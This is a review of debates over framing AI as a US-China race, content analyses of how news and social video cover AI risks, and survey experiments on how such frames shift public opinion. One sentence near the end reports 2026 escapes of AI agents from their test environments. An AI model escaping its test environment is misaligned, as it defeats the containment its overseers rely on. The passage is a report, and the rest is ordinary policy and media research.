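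Rendall and colleagues raise that objection to Aschenbrenner, pointing out that the Trump administration has promised dominance but shown little concern about alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its designers intend. They add that China might attack before America's lead became overwhelming, and that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further, arguing that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself, because supporters of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate the private benefits and neglect the alternatives.

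Sarah Kreps defends speed on different grounds, arguing in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that developing AGI faster could make relations between the great powers more stable. One reason given in this literature is that AI might be less prone than leaders to misperception in a crisis. This benefit would not depend on the United States reaching AGI before China. Rendall and colleagues reply that a system short of superintelligence might miss things that people grasp by intuition, and that enemies might manipulate it.

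### How Chinese officials describe AI

If China were trying to reach superintelligence first, many objections to the race frame would lose their force. Chinese official texts do describe a competition. China's 2017 national AI plan called AI a new focus of international competition, and in 2018 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that China should occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. In April 2025 he told the Politburo that China should master advanced chips and basic software, and warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". The computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, that AI was a commanding height in the competition among major powers.

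Abiri takes such statements as evidence that the Party sees AI as a zero-sum contest for national survival. His quotations support a narrower conclusion, because they concern self-reliance and control of essential technology, a natural worry for a country that cannot buy the best chips. None of them describes superintelligence as a prize that the first country to reach it will keep.

China's planning documents are less dramatic. According to Transformer, the "AI+" initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on spreading AI through industry, partly to support the economy as the population ages. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for AGI. The usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI". The state's economic planning agency has compared AI to the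 steam engine, electricity and the internet, as American writers do when they expect gradual change.

Abroad, Chinese officials present the United States as the aggressor. At the UN Security Council in 2023, Ambassador Zhang Jun accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and obstructing others. At the first AI safety summit, held in Britain later that year, a Chinese vice minister said that all countries had an equal right to develop and use AI. Beijing also rejects talk of a "new cold war" as a smear and accuses Washington of a "cold war mentality", according to He and Heeks in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*. The Chinese government has its own one-sided frame, in which American containment is the problem and freedom to develop is the remedy.

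Official texts are an imperfect guide to intentions. The US government did not announce the Manhattan Project, and Abiri acknowledges that outsiders have to infer China's policy from public messages and successive drafts of rules. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. But a state-led race to AGI would be hard to hide completely, because the government would have to gather scarce chips in a few places, and a Transformer article reports no sign of that. An article in The Wire China also concludes that China does not appear to be racing towards AGI, but both articles draw on Ó hÉigeartaigh's research, so they are not independent assessments.

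### How talk of a race could start one

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking about one. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that mainly American speakers had created and spread the story that China was racing to superintelligence, and warned that the story could become self-fulfilling.

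In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) sets out the process he fears. An American company that wants government support tells Washington that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world. Chinese officials read this too. If they believe it, they must expect that falling behind will permanently return China to the subordinate position it held under foreign powers in the century before 1949. Washington meanwhile acts on the warning and restricts chip exports. Beijing restricts its own exports of gallium and germanium, metals used in making chips, and in May 2024 starts a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. Americans then cite China's response as proof that the race is real, and ask for more money and tighter controls.

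Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. Each government takes a step to protect itself, which makes the other feel less safe, and both end up in more danger although neither wanted a conflict. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which a cornered China looks for leverage over the United States, possibly over Taiwan.

China did restrict those metals and finance its chip industry after the American controls, but there is little evidence that talk of a race, rather than the controls themselves, caused this. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai when the White House released the Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant told her that the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.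 The remark fits the theory, but it is one person's account.

China's ambitions also predate most of the race talk. The 2024 chip fund was the third in a decade, so the first came well before the American controls and before the race frame was common in Washington. Another difficulty is that the critics say both that China is not racing to AGI and that race talk will make it race. American speakers have been announcing the race since 2017, so if the effect were strong, it should have appeared by now. A defender of the critics could answer that few people took superintelligence seriously until recently, so the dangerous version of the message has only begun to reach Chinese leaders. That may be right, in which case the years from 2017 to 2024 are a poor test of the effect.

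People who favour the race frame reply that the rivalry is real whatever anyone calls it. A review by He and Heeks of 62 academic publications on the "AI cold war" found a good deal of support for this. AI's military and civilian uses are hard to separate, both governments are investing in it, and China's army is preparing for what it calls "intelligentized warfare". Even Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that race talk reflected real changes in strategy. On this view, the Chinese government wants Taiwan and is arming to get it, whether or not diplomats use the word "race".

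Most critics would accept that description but object to what the word "race" adds to it. Countries can compete for decades in trade or military power without either expecting to win outright, whereas "race" implies that someone will win soon and that slowing down is the worst mistake. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the American security think tank CNAS, described the arms race narrative as both a mistaken view of AI's risks and a source of new ones. He and Heeks's critics add that Americans have often overestimated rivals, as they did with the missile gap. But underestimating a rival can also be harmful. In 2023, China's best models were far behind, and few Americans expected them to be as close as they were two years later.

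### Race language and the 2026 talks

The race frame has not ruled out cooperation. Trump and Xi talked about AI three times in 2026, and at the Beijing summit in May they agreed to set up a government dialogue. Trump cancelled his testing order that same month to protect the lead over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the official in line to lead the talks, had written shortly before the summit that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard.

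Xi visited Washington in September. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the US government had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Common Dreams judged that neither meeting had achieved much of substance. The same month, Trump proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

When the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI…* (November 2026), Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement issued after the talks included this.

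Leaders can evidently talk of a race and still hold summits and set up hotlines. During the Cold War, Kennedy campaigned on a missile gap that did not exist, then signed a test ban with the Soviet Union three years later. The results announced in 2026 do fit a more limited version of the critics' claim, because a dialogue, an incident channel and a promise of human control would leave both countries free to build more powerful models as fast as they can. Abiri expects this outcome, arguing that the race mindset makes each power wary of any binding limit that might restrain it more than its rival. He notes that the only firm commitment in the declaration from the 2023 British summit was to meet again.

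The race frame is only one possible reason for such modest results. Neither government has a reliable way to check what the other is training, the Taiwan dispute limits trust, and arms control was slow even when leaders wanted it. The strongest test would be an agreement that slowed both countries somewhat, such as one requiring testing before release. They had reached no such agreement by early December 2026, though the talks had been running for only seven months.

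## What news coverage and social video say about AI

Speeches and lobbying papers show that American officials and companies often describe AI as a race with China. Researchers use content analysis to measure how often newspapers repeat that description, and how much of what people watch on TikTok is about China, extinction or the atomic bomb.

### How researchers count

Researchers first choose a corpus, the collection of texts they will count, usually by searching a database for keywords such as "artificial intelligence". They then write a codebook, which defines each category and explains when a text belongs in it. Two or more people independently apply the codebook to the same sample. If they agree closely enough, they divide the remaining texts among themselves.

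The percentage of matching answers exaggerates agreement when a subject is rare. Suppose two coders read the same 100 articles, each marks five as mentioning extinction, and only three of the five match. They disagree about four articles and so agree on 96 percent, but mostly because nearly all the articles obviously had nothing to do with extinction. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

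α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Here the observed disagreement is 4 percent. Coders who placed the same ten marks at random would disagree about roughly 9.5 percent of the articles, so alpha is about 0.58, below the minimum of 0.80 that researchers generally want.

For large collections, researchers now have a language model do most of the coding and check a sample against human coding. Precision is the share of the model's labels that the human coders agree with, and recall is the share of the human coders' cases that the model finds. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Recall divided by precision gives the ratio of the model's total to the human coders' total, so a model with a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 0.60 counts 25 percent too many cases. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) tests models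 separately on picking relevant articles, developing a codebook and detecting frames, to see whether a model that suits one task also suits the others.

Detecting a frame is harder than detecting a topic. "Jobs" is a topic, while a frame might present job losses as the fault of greedy companies that the state should restrain. In *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, Graves-Sandriman (2026) criticizes some published frame analyses for only listing topics. To study 240 British newspaper articles on generative AI from 2023, she read 20 closely, built word lists from the themes she found, and searched all 240 for those words. She then checked each match in context, since a search for "revolutionary" also returns "hardly revolutionary". The frames she found included Revolutionary and Human-Like.

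### Race language before ChatGPT

In 2020 CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studies security and technology, published *Mainframes*, a provisional count of race language. The paper covers more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs. It counts those that use a "competition" frame, which describes AI development as a race between two or more actors. The number of articles using this frame rose, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015.

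Most articles used the frame to explain the state of the world. A growing share used it to call for change or criticised it, and both were more common in Defense One, which publishes opinion, than in the news agency Reuters. The Americans who most often used it to call for change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department.

Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, extended the work to 7.9 million articles from 325 American sources between 2012 and 2020. They found 125,567 that mentioned AI and searched these for signs of four frames. To detect the competition frame, they looked for words such as "Sputnik", "arms race", "battle" or "rivalry" within 20 characters of a mention of AI. The other three frames were "killer robots" (autonomous weapons), "world without work" (machines replacing workers) and "economic gold rush" (AI as a source of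 enormous wealth).

| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Year its share peaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 2015 |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 2015 |

Competition was the most common of the four frames, and in 2020 it appeared about as often as the other three combined. The killer robots frame almost matched it in 2015, when a campaign to ban such weapons was especially active, but was the rarest by 2020. Imbrie and colleagues inferred that talk of competition had spread from specialist foreign policy outlets to general ones. That inference is shaky because it relies on comparing two studies with different sources and methods.

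More than 95 percent of the AI articles used none of the four frames. Many of these were plain financial reporting or mentioned AI as a feature of some product. The researchers read 250 of the articles that the keyword rules had not matched and found six that arguably did use a frame. If that sample was typical, the rules missed around 2,900 articles, nearly as many as the 3,207 they found, and about one AI article in twenty used at least one of the frames.

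The competition figure is also a poor measure of talk about China. These articles mentioned Google more than any other organisation, because the definition included rivalry between companies. Three press release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, account for 509 of the 1,702 uses, or 30 percent. The database also lacked The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post. CSET's counts show that competitive language was common relative to other dramatic language about AI before 2021, but not that Americans were constantly reading about a race between states. The counts end well before DeepSeek and Kimi K3.

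### Which dangers the news covers

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, counted the harms that news articles attribute to AI. They searched GDELT, a database of online news from around the world, for 41 English AI-related keywords in coverage from January 2022 to October 2024. After they removed corporate blogs and outlets without a usable rating of political bias, they had 163,314 links. Because of paywalls and dead pages, they could retrieve the text of only 42,853 articles, from 27 countries.

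OpenAI's GPT-4o then summarised the harms, which it found in 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries by hand and agreed almost perfectly (alpha 0.97). GPT-4o did much worse at the same task (average F1 score 0.60), so the researchers kept only six broad categories. In each, the model had found at least 70 percent of the cases that people found.

Among articles that reported a harm, 50.6 percent mentioned a "societal" one, mainly economic damage or deception. Legal and rights problems, such as privacy violations and discrimination, appeared in 32.9 percent. Existential risk appeared in 7.24 percent, ahead only of environmental damage at 1.86 percent. In some of the six categories, only a little over 60 percent of the model's labels were right. If existential risk was one of them, its true share was probably somewhat lower.

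Nirit Weiss-Blatt complains that stories about extinction crowd out nearer problems. By these figures, articles on discrimination were almost twice as common as articles on existential risk, and articles on economic harm were more than three times as common. But existential risk received about four times as much coverage as environmental damage, one of the subjects she thinks journalists neglect. Her complaint is therefore more plausible for energy and water use than for discrimination.

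Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 percent versus 6.8 percent). The figure was 23.1 percent among right-leaning outlets in Oceania, but it may be unreliable because the sample included few articles from them. Europe and the Middle East had the highest regional shares, at about 9 percent, and Africa had the lowest.

A second study by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), applied a different list of harms to news coverage from six countries. GPT-4o performed far better with this list, scoring 0.90 against 300 hand-coded summaries. Socioeconomic and environmental harm led in the United States and South Africa, while deliberate misuse led in Britain, Australia, India and Israel.

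The list for the six countries groups existential risk with ordinary malfunctions under "AI system safety, failures and limitations." That category appeared in 20.0 percent of American articles that reported a harm and 21.4 percent of Israeli ones, the highest share of any country. Warnings of extinction must account for a smaller share, but the published figures don't show how much smaller.

In the comparison of American outlets, articles about discrimination and toxic content made up 36.1 percent of the harm coverage in right-leaning outlets and 24.9 percent in left-leaning ones. These shares combine different concerns. Many of the articles in right-leaning outlets were complaints that AI was biased against conservatives, or that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour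 and a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match.

The two sides also covered AI safety differently. Right-leaning outlets wrote about the end of humankind or the loss of control over civilisation, while left-leaning ones wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards. The right-leaning sample was small, at about 460 of 7,893 American articles, and the examples were chosen as illustrations and not counted. But the pattern matches the results across the 27 countries, where existential risk also had a larger share in right-leaning outlets.

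According to Allaham and colleagues, Brennen (2018) found that right-leaning British outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, including national security, while left-leaning ones stressed ethics. Roe and Perkins found no strong political divide in British headlines published after ChatGPT's release. Both findings may be right, since headlines are a small part of an article.

### Whom journalists quote

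A journalist's choice of sources strongly predicts how favourable an article is. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, studied 208 articles about AI that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT. Three graduate students coded the articles for 40 variables, and the agreement between them (alpha) was generally above 0.80.

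Benefits dominated in 46 percent of the articles and costs in 37 percent. Benefits dominated in 71 percent of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, and in 12 percent of those that quoted nobody with a stake. This doesn't prove that the sources caused the tone, since a journalist covering a product launch will call the company, and one investigating a failure will call its critics. Activists appeared in only eight articles.

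The main complaint in these newspapers was that AI did not work very well. More than half the articles mentioned its shortcomings, and only five of the 208 mentioned massive job losses. Ninety percent of the articles focused on the present. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" rarely appeared, and journalists who used them tended to be critical.

Vicsek and colleagues write that only "a few" articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. They give no exact figure, but extinction does not appear in their chart of costs, which includes every type found in at least 5 percent of the articles. One category in the chart, "unforeseen risk, or run-away train", appeared in 9 percent of the articles and may include some related fears.

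Studies disagree about how the tone of AI news coverage has changed. According to Graves-Sandriman's review, a study of American news from 2009 to 2018 found that coverage became more negative, while a larger study of British and American news from 1980 to 2020 found that it became more positive. In *Framing Generative AI*, Lee and Park (2026) looked instead at which areas of life the coverage concerned, and found that The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal most often discussed generative AI's effects on society and the economy.

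### Machines that think and want

Researchers can also study the grammar of coverage. A sentence such as "the chatbot wanted to please its user" presents a program as pursuing its own goals, the kind of AI that people worried about existential risk fear. Such language also makes the product sound more impressive, so critics of the industry often object to it.

Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026), in *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, collected 18,032 English-language articles published between 2022 and 2024 by 15 outlets in Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East. Of these, 1,631 were mainly about large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Software found 2,188 sentences in which such a model was the grammatical subject, and people coded them, with intercoder alphas of 0.76 and 0.78.

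The study distinguished language that presents a model as an agent, a thing that acts, from language that also gives it a mind. About 45.5 percent of the articles on language models presented them as agents. Only 8.8 percent credited them with thinking, knowing or something similar. Those articles made up 0.8 percent of the whole collection. None attributed feelings to them. Mental language varied by outlet but not by region, and The New York Times, the Straits Times and the news agency AFP used it more than others.

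Some journalists used mental language because they were repeating companies' descriptions, some used it as shorthand, and some used it as an attack, as when they called chatbots "bullshitters". Counting human-like verbs is therefore a poor way to measure hype or fear. Nguyen and Wischnewski's published categories do not show what share of the coverage was about existential risk. The researchers used a computer to group the 18,032 articles by vocabulary, and the dominant theme everywhere was technology as business. Among secondary themes, risk and ethics were more common in Europe and North America, and education and industry were more common in Asia.

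*AI as We Describe It* (2025) compares how news, research press, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit describe language models in health care. In all five, people usually described the models as things. Descriptions on TikTok and Reddit varied most in how human-like they made the models sound, with extreme cases such as "my ChatGPT therapist just knows what's up in my mind".

### What people watch on TikTok and YouTube

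*Memes > Doom*, published in 2026 by the newsletter Free Systems, is the main count of recent video. It covers about 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos from that year that matched keywords associated with positive or negative feelings about AI and together had more than two billion views. The researchers transcribed the videos, then used Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 to remove irrelevant ones and classify the rest by topic and by whether they embraced or opposed AI. They set the models' thresholds by checking samples by hand but published no agreement or F1 scores.

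The study called the two sides "adopters" and "resisters", and adopter videos outnumbered resister videos by about three to one. It then weighted each topic by reach, so a video with a million views counted a thousand times as much as one with a thousand.

| Adopting videos | Share of reach | Resisting videos | Share of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memes and effects | 43% | Theft of creative work | 22% |
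| Career and productivity | 25% | Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
| Creative tools | 15% | Job displacement | 13% |
| Education | 8% | General dislike of AI | 13% |
| AI companions | 4% | Existential risk | 8% |
| Scientific breakthroughs | 1% | Energy and data centres | 6% |

Existential risk took 8 percent of resisting reach, and resisting videos were about a quarter of the total, so it took roughly 2 percent of the reach of all classified videos. If every one of the two billion views belonged to a classified video, that would be about 40 million views. The 2 percent depends on several assumptions:

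- **The three-to-one ratio applies to views.** The newsletter mentions videos that "outnumber" others, which suggests a count of videos. If the two sides had equal reach, the share would be 4 percent. If adopters had five times the reach, it would be 1.3 percent.
- **Only resisting videos discuss existential risk.** A cheerful video that joked about a robot takeover would probably have counted as a meme.
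- **One topic per video is enough.** A video about job losses that ended with a warning of extinction would have counted under jobs.
- **Neutral videos don't matter.** The calculation leaves out any video that the models classified as neither adopting nor resisting, such as a balanced news report.

The ratio depends on choices that other researchers might make differently. A reader of the newsletter questioned whether an AI-generated meme shows a positive attitude to AI, since its creator may just have found an easy way to make people laugh. Without memes and effects, the ratio would fall to about 1.7 to one and the share for existential risk would rise to about 3 percent. Another reader pointed out that people also watch things they dislike, so a view is not an endorsement. The search words matter too, since a list with more hostile words would have produced more hostile videos.

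The label "existential risk" also covered a broad range of videos, including a TikTok video about Anthropic's Mythos model getting "into the wrong hands", which is a fear of misuse, and another that called AI demonic. Many of the most popular videos in the category showed well-known figures such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton giving their views, so this part of everyday talk came largely from the elite debate.

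None of the published categories was about rivalry between states. The listed topics cover 81 percent of the reach of videos classified as resisting and 96 percent of the reach of those classified as adopting. Even if all the remaining reach came from videos about the United States and China, rivalry would account for only about 8 percent of classified reach, and the real figure is presumably far lower. Some videos in the listed categories may have mentioned China, but the researchers did not count them.

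The newsletter concludes that the popular conversation about AI is "far more normal" than the elite one. AI companies talk about transforming the economy, safety groups about extinction, and politicians about data centres. People on TikTok share videos of dancing pandas, tips for finding a job, and anger about stolen art. Videos about job loss were often personal, and many blamed a particular person, such as Mark Zuckerberg. They concerned service and manual work more than office work.

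The evidence for what the videos say is stronger than the evidence that they differ from elite speech, because the researchers did not code any elite speech by the same rules. The closest comparison is with news. Existential risk made up 8 percent of the reach of resisting videos and 7.24 percent of the news articles that reported a harm in 27 countries. The years and units differ, but video does not seem to give extinction much less space among its complaints than news did. Video and news differ more clearly on theft of creative work, which is the largest complaint on video but only one part of the legal category in the news study.

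*Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025) also found that videos with more views, likes and comments often showed creative or practical uses of AI, and suggested that general audiences prefer current issues to distant possibilities. Tina Law, a sociologist at UC Davis, is building a database of more than 50,000 YouTube videos about AI from 2019 to 2025 to find out who appears as an expert. In preliminary remarks, she describes a very mixed collection that includes explainers by AI companies and videos made entirely by AI.

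### Why the shares of existential risk differ

| Study | Material | Existential risk | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imbrie and colleagues | US news and press releases, 2012–2020 | At most 0.4% | All articles mentioning AI |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Three US dailies, 2021–2022 | "A few" of 208, apparently under 5% | Articles mainly about AI |
| Allaham and colleagues | News in 27 countries, 2022–2024 | 7.24% | Articles reporting a harm |
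| Allaham and colleagues | News in six countries, 2022–2024 | Not separate; under 21.4% in every country | Articles reporting a harm |
| Nguyen and Wischnewski | 15 outlets, 2022–2024 | No figure | |
| *Memes > Doom* | TikTok and YouTube, 2026 | 8% | Views of resisting videos |

Much of the difference comes from using different denominators. The 7.24 percent found in 27 countries is about 1,180 articles, or 2.8 percent of the 42,853 AI articles that Allaham and colleagues collected. That is close to the 2 percent estimated for classified video. Quoting 7 or 8 percent as the share of all AI content overstates it by a factor of three or four.

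The articles in Vicsek and colleagues' study came out before ChatGPT, when big newspapers were more likely to call AI disappointing than dangerous. The 27-country study includes 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. Neither study covers the 2026 escapes of AI agents from their test environments or the midterm campaign, so more recent coverage could look quite different.

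The studies also define the subject differently. Imbrie and colleagues used "existential risk" only as one search term for their killer robots frame. That whole frame appeared in 0.4 percent of AI articles, so the search term could have added at most that share. Allaham and colleagues included loss of control over AI that leads to war, and the Free Systems researchers included fears of misuse.

Most of these studies count mentions, so an article that argues at length that AI could cause extinction counts the same as one that mocks the idea or raises it in a closing sentence. The share of content that seriously argues for existential risk must then be smaller than the share that mentions it. But readers may remember one frightening story better than a dozen about privacy, and article counts can't measure that.

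### Chinese-language coverage

All the large news counts in the table used English-language articles, including those from Asia. Studies of Chinese-language material address different questions. *Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?* used 140,000 articles from 2015 to 2018 to compare People's Daily Online, an official outlet, with the social platform WeChat. The researchers expected WeChat users to challenge the official narrative, but the two platforms were surprisingly similar, and industry and political actors dominated both.

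Mao and Shi-Kupfer (2021), in *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, found lively discussion of AI ethics on two Chinese social media platforms among scholars, people in the industry, journalists and the public. They searched specifically for discussion of ethics, so their finding doesn't rule out that most WeChat articles followed the official line.

A study of Chinese state-aligned media by Van Noort (2024), summarised by Biały and colleagues, found national pride and optimism throughout and almost no mention of risk. That does not hold for all Chinese journalism. Sixth Tone's *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?* describes dozens of investigations by Chinese outlets into how AI affects people's lives and work. The 18 Chinese journalists Kuai (2026) interviewed for *Navigating the AI Hype* mostly described AI as a practical tool and their own coverage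 as balanced. These are journalists' views of their own work, though, and reporters anywhere would probably call their coverage balanced.

The most direct evidence on existential risk comes from a small sample. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* draws on more than 60 items in mainland Chinese media about four Western essays on advanced AI. The Chinese summaries treated the safety concerns as urgent and credible but often left out competition between the United States and China. The sample includes only items about those essays, so it can't show how often Chinese media discuss extinction in general.

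No published study appears to count how often Chinese-language news or video uses the race frame, mentions existential risk or compares AI with nuclear weapons. The closest study of race language, by Dennis Nguyen and Erik Hekman (2022), compared The Washington Post with the South China Morning Post, an English-language Hong Kong newspaper. Claims that the Chinese public hears mostly about a race, or hardly hears about extinction, therefore go beyond the evidence.

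### No count of nuclear analogies

Nobody seems to have counted nuclear analogies in English-language news or social video either. Hatz reviewed scholarly works, which she selected because they used the comparison. Imbrie and colleagues grouped "Sputnik" and "Cold War" under competition and did not report them separately. The idea that nuclear weapons are now the dominant comparison for AI is based on the impressions of people who read widely on the subject, and those impressions may be accurate for policy essays but not for TikTok.

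Researchers could count nuclear analogies in coverage of AI, but a search for "nuclear" near "AI" would also return articles about nuclear-powered data centres and the use of AI in controlling nuclear weapons, neither of which is an analogy. Searching for "Manhattan Project" and "Oppenheimer" would work better, although "Oppenheimer" would also return reviews of the 2023 film. Coders would then have to record which nuclear case each speaker used and what policy they used it to support.

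## Experiments on how frames change opinion

Survey experiments can test whether nuclear analogies change people's minds, because researchers randomly assign which message each participant sees. Even a complete count of these analogies would show only how often people encounter them.

### Why chance has to decide

People tend to pick analogies that suit their politics. When Schuman and Corning asked Americans to choose a historical analogy for the Iraq War, 84 percent of Democrats chose Vietnam, compared with 41 percent of Republicans. People who opposed the war may have chosen Vietnam because they opposed it, so a link between the analogy and the opinion does not show that the analogy changed the opinion. Metaphors for AI raise the same problem. According to *From tools to thieves* (2025), people who think of AI as a "friend" or a "teacher" trust it more, but the trust may have come first.

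Audiences also select themselves. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, their median estimate of the probability of existential risk from advanced AI was 70 percent. That figure describes people interested enough in the subject to attend.

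Random assignment avoids both problems because each group gets about the same mix of Democrats, worried people and heavy chatbot users. Researchers often divide the difference between the groups' average answers by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers vary, and call the result *d*. A *d* of 0.2 is small. It means that a random person who read the message would hold a stronger view than a random person who didn't about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the message had no effect.

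### What one reading cannot show

Most experiments on AI messages measure opinion minutes after a single reading. The best recent evidence on how long effects last comes from experiments in which a chatbot tried to persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked with a chatbot for an average of about nine minutes, and between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect remained a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that much less of the effect lasted. The chatbot's effect fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again, and the effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4. A headline has a weaker influence than a conversation, so its effect probably fades at least as fast, though seeing similar headlines every week may renew it.

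A change of opinion may not lead to action either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with a chatbot raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points on some topics, including nuclear disarmament. But the size of the effect on opinion did not predict the size of the effect on signing. Researchers who measure only opinions therefore can't tell a campaigner which message will get people to act. A few now count signatures as well, as Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) did in an experiment on AI and jobs with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy.

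Only one of the AI experiments described below tested what happens when people hear both sides.

### Hopeful and frightening messages

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a definition of AI. One group then read a sentence saying that AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems (the "social progress" frame). A second group read that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity" (the "Pandora's box" frame). A third group read both sentences, and a control group read neither.

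The researchers averaged answers to three questions, on developing AI, funding it publicly and banning it, into a score from 0 to 4. People who read the hopeful sentence scored 2.59 on average, and those who read the frightening one scored 2.41. The difference was statistically significant but small (*d* = 0.17), and neither group differed reliably from the control group, which scored 2.50. People who read both sentences scored 2.55, also close to the control group. The opposing frames may have cancelled out, but each had little effect even on its own.

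Bingaman's team also varied the pictures, using images of Siri and Alexa, friendly robots, or the film villains Skynet and Ultron. The images made no difference to support on average, but matching them to the text did seem to matter. Support was 2.70 among people who saw Siri and Alexa with the hopeful sentence, and 2.22 among those who saw Skynet and Ultron with the frightening one. However, each of the 16 combinations of text and image had only about 120 people, and the highest and lowest of 16 averages tend to be far apart even by chance.

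In a May 2024 experiment, published in the journal Science Communication in 2025, some Americans read a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI would improve health care, jobs, public safety and education. Others read an article of similar length on how AI would make the same things worse, and a control group read only a definition of AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, the hopeful article raised expectations of AI's effects by 0.40 and the frightening one lowered them by 0.80. The frightening article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 and reduced trust in science generally by 0.22, while the hopeful article changed neither.

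These effects are several times larger than the 2021 ones, but they call for caution. The survey removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a rule that could not affect the control group because it had no article to read. The control group ended with 1,330 people and the other two with 829 and 877. Unless the researchers made the control group larger on purpose, the rule removed many impatient readers from the article groups only, which undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. The paper also reports identical effects (a rise of 0.24 and a fall of 0.67) on support for developing AI and on the judgment that its benefits outweigh its risks, which may be a copying error. Each mock article combined half a dozen arguments, so the results don't show which of them worked.

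Hopeful messages about a narrower subject can weaken support for regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic about that effect, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies.

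### An arms race with China

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, ran what remains the closest thing to a randomised test of the race frame. In 2018 they surveyed 2,000 American adults, so about 500 saw each version. Everybody first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more. The other groups each read one short article:

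- The **nationalist** article urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- The **danger** article warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk.
- The **common humanity** article gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then rated two statements. One called for more investment in military AI even if it made the arms race worse, and the other called for cooperation with China even if the United States lost some of its advantages. Only the danger article changed the ratings. It lowered agreement with military investment but had no clear effect on support for cooperation.

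The size of that change is uncertain because the relevant GovAI chapter, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, says agreement fell "by 27%" without specifying 27 percent of what. It could mean 27 percentage points, which would be a surprisingly large effect for one short article, or 27 percent of the control group's average. It most likely means a fall of 0.27 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), about a quarter of the step from agreeing to being neutral. The effect would then be similar in size to Bingaman's gap of 0.18, which is on a scale of the same length.

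Even the direction of the effect is somewhat uncertain. The common humanity article contained the same warning about war and had no effect, so the danger article's apparent effect may have been because of Musk or due to chance. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons. If no article had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one passing the usual 5 percent test would still be about one in four.

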